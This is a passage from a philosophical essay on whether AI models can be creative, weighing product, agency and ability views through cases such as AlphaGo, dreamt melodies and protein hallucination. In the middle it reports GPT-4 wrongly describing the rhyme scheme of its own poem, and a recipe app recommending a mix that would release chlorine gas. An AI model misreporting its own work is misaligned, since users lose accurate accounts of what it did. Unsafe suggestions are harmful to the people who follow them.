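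A four-year-old who draws a dragon has a purpose and plenty of curiosity but little responsibility, and few people would deny that her drawing can be creative. A model might have a purpose in a limited sense without being conscious or responsible. Whether models can be creative on the agency view therefore depends on which of these traits it requires. Pearson and colleagues write that AI systems seem unable to represent their target outputs in advance, "even approximately". This is too strong, because Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending in that word, though this doesn't show that it consciously wanted to write the word.

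In a 2019 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the philosopher Sean Kelly ties creativity to the standards of a human community. He argues that the composer Arnold Schoenberg was creative in giving up the traditional system of keys partly because people could see in his music a vision that mattered to them. A machine that generated similar notes by abandoning keys would not be creative for that reason alone. This view explains why some novelties seem empty, but it also makes creativity depend on how people receive a work. If a community did find such a vision in a machine's music, Kelly would need a further reason to deny that the machine was creative.

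### Creativity as an ability

Langland-Hassan looks for something between intention and accident. If you strum a guitar tuned to a chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, even if you had no particular notes in mind. He argues that training tunes a network in a similar way, and that experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. What the network or the songwriter produces can therefore be neither accidental nor intended.

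Pearson and colleagues think this is nearly right, but that one good result is not enough. They wouldn't call a machine creative if it produced one painting and then broke down. On their account, calling something creative means inferring that its internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly. Repeated success and adapting to obstacles are both evidence of this ability.

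A stated intention is also evidence that a success wasn't luck, as when someone announces that she will write a sad song and then writes a good one. Pearson and colleagues think this is why intention has seemed essential when it is only one sign among several. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it carefully and overcame many obstacles in writing it, which suggests that she could have written another.

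This is the most convincing explanation of why the spilled paint doesn't count. But Pearson and colleagues also say that the ability must work in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random) fashion", as if the two terms meant the same thing. Natural selection isn't random, because it tends to preserve whatever helps organisms reproduce, but it has no goal. Since Pearson and colleagues want to count evolution as creative, they should require only that the process is not random.

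### Five test cases

The table shows what each view implies about five cases, assuming that the result is new and valuable each time.

| Case | Product view | Agency view | Ability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Creative | Not creative | Creative |
| A lucky spill of paint | Creative | Not creative | Not creative |
| A melody from a dream | Creative | Doubtful | Creative, if the dreamer could do it again |
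| An improvised solo | Creative | Creative | Creative |
| A model's poem | Creative | Depends on the kind of agency required | Creative, if the model can do it again |

Currie and Turner (2023) argue in *Creativity Without Agency* that evolution is creative. One of their examples is the ceratopsids, dinosaurs such as *Triceratops* that evolved a wide variety of horns and frills from one basic design. Agency theorists have to say that evolution is creative only in a loose sense, much as a river "seeks" the sea. This is a small concession. Nature is a bigger problem for the product view, which implies that an unusually beautiful sunset is creative. Paul and Stokes think nobody would seriously say that.

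A defender of the product view could reply that the spilled painting is creative even though the person who spilled the paint isn't. This is consistent, but calling a painting "creative" then means only that it is new and good.

The dreamt melody is the hardest case for the agency view. Paul McCartney woke with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head. Unsure where it came from, he asked other people whether they recognised it. He kept the tune and wrote words for it on purpose, but most people would say the tune itself was creative. An agency theorist could answer that it grew out of his years of deliberate practice. This is close to Langland-Hassan's idea of tuning, and if the answer works, training might do for a model what practice did for McCartney.

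All three views allow that improvisers can be creative. A saxophonist may not know how her solo will end, but she means to play one and responds to each phrase as she hears it. Gaut even thinks creativity requires some ignorance of this kind, because carrying out a plan would not be creative if the artist knew in advance exactly what the result would be and how to reach it. So a model's lack of a complete plan when it starts writing a poem doesn't count against its creativity.

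Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 for a twelve-line poem on whether AI is truly creative. He thinks the poem is not bad by ordinary standards, though he admits that a professional poet would probably disagree. He also asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, because the philosopher Amy Kind has suggested that we recognise imagination in other people partly from their accounts of how they work. GPT-4 replied that it had chosen an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB, so an explanation that might have been evidence of creative understanding was a hallucination. Artists can usually identify their own rhyme schemes, even though they often can't say where their ideas came from.

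### Intending to be creative and intending to make something

*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity* states that a model does not intend to be creative. Many creative people don't intend to be creative either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an inventor who built an award-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977 because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. In one experiment, students thought of more creative titles for short stories when researchers offered them money.

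Gaut contrasts creativity with generosity. Someone who gives to charity only to look good isn't generous, but someone who paints only for fame can still be creative. Matthew Kieran argues that the highest kind of creativity requires people to value it for its own sake, but he doesn't require this of all creativity.

Trying to be creative can even get in the way of creativity. The songwriter Paul Simon, whom Langland-Hassan quotes, says that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, because otherwise he writes predictable things. If a model has no intention to be original, the same is sometimes true of good songwriters.

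Whether the maker must intend to make something at all is more controversial. Langland-Hassan argues that songs from the subconscious are not intentionally generated. Young, for example, says that he sits down to write, stops as soon as he starts thinking, and begins again when an idea comes "out of nowhere". But these statements don't show that intention is absent. Young sits down to write and follows a method, and Simon deliberately tries not to think. Both men intended to write a song, even though they didn't intend the particular words in advance.

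A model may have something similar. When a user asks for a poem, the network presumably represents the kind of text it has to produce and uses that representation to guide the writing. This would count as an intention to write a poem under the modest definition. It remains a guess, because the experiments on couplets found such a state for the last word of a line but not for a whole poem.

### Where value can be checked

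In Go, winning is a test of value. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with strategies that experts didn't recognise, and people could see that its moves were new and good without settling what it intended. Langland-Hassan cites a study by Shin and colleagues, who found that the quality and variety of human players' moves increased significantly after Go programs appeared.

AlphaGo also has a clearer aim than a language model. It looks ahead, estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and chooses its moves accordingly. It therefore represents winning as an outcome and acts on that representation, but it has no goal of being original. If its moves were creative, their creativity served another goal, as it did with the inventor's aircraft.

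Mathematics allows a stricter check. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, no matter who or what found the proof. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is new and interesting, but they can do this without knowing the prover's intentions.

But even a new and important proof might not be creative. Suppose a program lists every possible proof in order of length until it reaches one that works. Helliwell reports that Gaut doesn't count a mechanical search as creative, and Gaut seems to be right in this example. Although the mathematician who started the program intended to find a proof, the search lacks any judgement about which proofs are worth trying. AlphaGo, by contrast, has learned which moves are promising, and it considers only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

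### Intentions supplied by other people

Even if a model intends nothing, its output is rarely an accident like the spilled paint, because somebody asked for it. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 for a prompt that would produce an interesting image about creativity and AI, then gave the prompt to Midjourney, an image generator. His request explains why the picture exists, but not why it looks the way it does. Someone who commissions a portrait also intends it to exist, yet we credit the painter.

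Pearson and colleagues deny that the creativity belongs to the users or the programmers, because neither can accurately envision what the system will produce. By that reasoning, Young isn't the creative source of his songs either, since he can't envision them in advance. The comparison with commissioning a portrait gives a better reason. Someone who types a short prompt makes few of the choices that determine whether the picture is any good.

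Other users make many more of these choices. Someone who generates 200 pictures, rejects 199 and can explain why has exercised the choice, evaluation and judgement that Gaut associates with creativity. Agency theorists can therefore credit the user without deciding whether the model is an agent. In *Attributing Creative Agency*, Bown (2015) criticises the common simplifying assumption that whoever or whatever contributed most directly to a work is its only creator.

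Some protein designers deliberately use a method they call "hallucination". Chakraborty and Masud suggest in their column that creativity through hallucination could help to develop new proteins, and their references include a 2021 *Nature* paper by Anishchenko and colleagues, *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*. Anishchenko's team started with random sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A network trained to predict the shapes of natural proteins predicted no clear shape for these sequences. A program then repeatedly changed the sequences, favouring changes that made the predicted shapes more definite.

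The team tried to make 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria. Tests on 27 were consistent with the predicted shapes, and the three structures the researchers determined in detail closely matched the predictions. The researchers intended to make new proteins that would fold, but nobody chose the shapes in advance, much as Young intends to write a song without knowing which song it will be.

The network's predictions about these proteins were proposals, which the researchers tested before claiming that they were right. The proteins are therefore not hallucinations in the sense of false statements presented as fact, and the example doesn't show that false statements are a source of creativity.

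In his objection to praising hallucination, Bown describes creativity as a search that involves both generating ideas and evaluating them, as when people brainstorm first and criticise the suggestions later. He calls this combination "adaptive" creativity, and uses "generative" creativity for processes that produce new things without any overall goal, such as natural selection.

He places GPT-4 in the generative category. It can criticise an idea, but he argues that it doesn't share the user's goals, so the user always has to make the final evaluation. A supermarket's recipe app shows what can happen without that evaluation. It recommended a new recipe for "aromatic water mix", a drink it described as refreshing, which would have produced chlorine gas.

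Bown's conclusion that creativity does not excuse inaccuracy is convincing whether or not models have intentions. His claim about goals is less convincing, since he acknowledges that a version of GPT-4 that wrote code, ran it and adapted to the results was already close to combining generation with evaluation.

### How people judge machine art

Theories of creativity often appeal to what people would ordinarily say, and researchers can test those claims. In 2022 Mikalonytė and Kneer published two experiments in which people read about a painting made by a human or a robot, either deliberately or by accident. Participants were about equally willing to call the human's and the robot's paintings art. They were much less willing to call the robot an artist than the human, partly because they were less inclined to think it had artistic intentions.

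This suggests that many people apply a product standard to the work and an agency standard to its maker. If so, the two views conflict less than philosophers suppose. But the participants judged art and artists, not creativity. A dull painting can be art, so the results don't necessarily apply to creativity.

A survey by Caterina Moruzzi, also from 2022, did ask about creativity. According to Pearson and colleagues, people rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise together. As they point out, this doesn't show that people judge whether something is an agent before judging whether it is creative. Someone impressed by a picture might instead become more willing to see its maker as an agent.

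Pearson and colleagues also counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appears in English-language books and news. Its use in books rose sharply from about 2017, which they take as a sign that authors and journalists are increasingly comfortable calling AI creative. They admit that some of these texts may deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for people who do creative work, just as "medical AI" means AI for use in medicine. The counts are therefore weak evidence about what people think creativity requires.

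Professional reviewers seem to judge the AI's role in a work by how good they think the work is. In *Generative AI In Art*, milescosmo quotes a 2025 study by Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman of reviews of AI art. Reviewers who thought a work was good often focused on the human artist and treated the AI as a tool. They often treated the AI as the main creator of works they thought were poor, and described it as empty of intention. If reviewers decide who made a work only after deciding whether they like it, their opinions are little help in deciding whether machines can be creative.

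### Credit and blame

If a model isn't to blame for its hallucinations because it doesn't intend them, it may seem to deserve no credit for its poems either. Stokes and Paul's argument lends some support to this conclusion, since they say that we neither praise nor blame agents for what they do accidentally.

However, lying and creativity require different intentions. A speaker must intend to deceive to be blamed for lying, while a poet needs at most an intention to write a poem to deserve credit for it. Someone who gives a friend the wrong date by mistake and writes a good poem the same afternoon hasn't lied, but still deserves credit for the poem. Similarly, a model could lack any intention to mislead and still have whatever intention creativity requires. The argument from symmetry works only if the model has no intentions at all, and the experiments on rhyme make that doubtful.

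Blame doesn't always require intention either. We blame a driver who injures someone through carelessness. If a model isn't to blame for a careless answer, it must be because it can't owe anyone care. Fenoglio takes roughly this view when he says that only people are accountable for what they do with a model's output. His argument seems to rule out moral credit as well, since moral credit is for doing more than one owes and a model can't owe anything.

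Creative credit may not work like moral credit, though. Kauppinen argues in *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* that creative achievements can deserve praise even when they are effortless, beyond the artist's control and independent of the artist's values. We admire McCartney for the tune he dreamed although he made no effort to produce it, whereas we wouldn't admire someone's honesty because they dreamed of returning a wallet. But Kauppinen still bases artistic merit at least partly on what he calls spontaneous agency, so his argument supports giving a model creative credit only if the model has that kind of agency.

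Pearson and colleagues avoid this problem by separating praise from approval. We can approve of a system's ability to produce good poems without thinking it deserves credit for them, and disapprove of its tendency to invent references without blaming it. On this account, credit and blame are symmetrical after all, because the model deserves neither, but the poem can still be creative and the reference is still false.

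The symmetry between credit and blame also applies to the people involved. A user who claims credit for a picture because she chose it from 200 should accept the blame if she chooses an invented reference for her essay. A company that presents its model's poems as its own achievement can't disclaim responsibility for the model's false statements.
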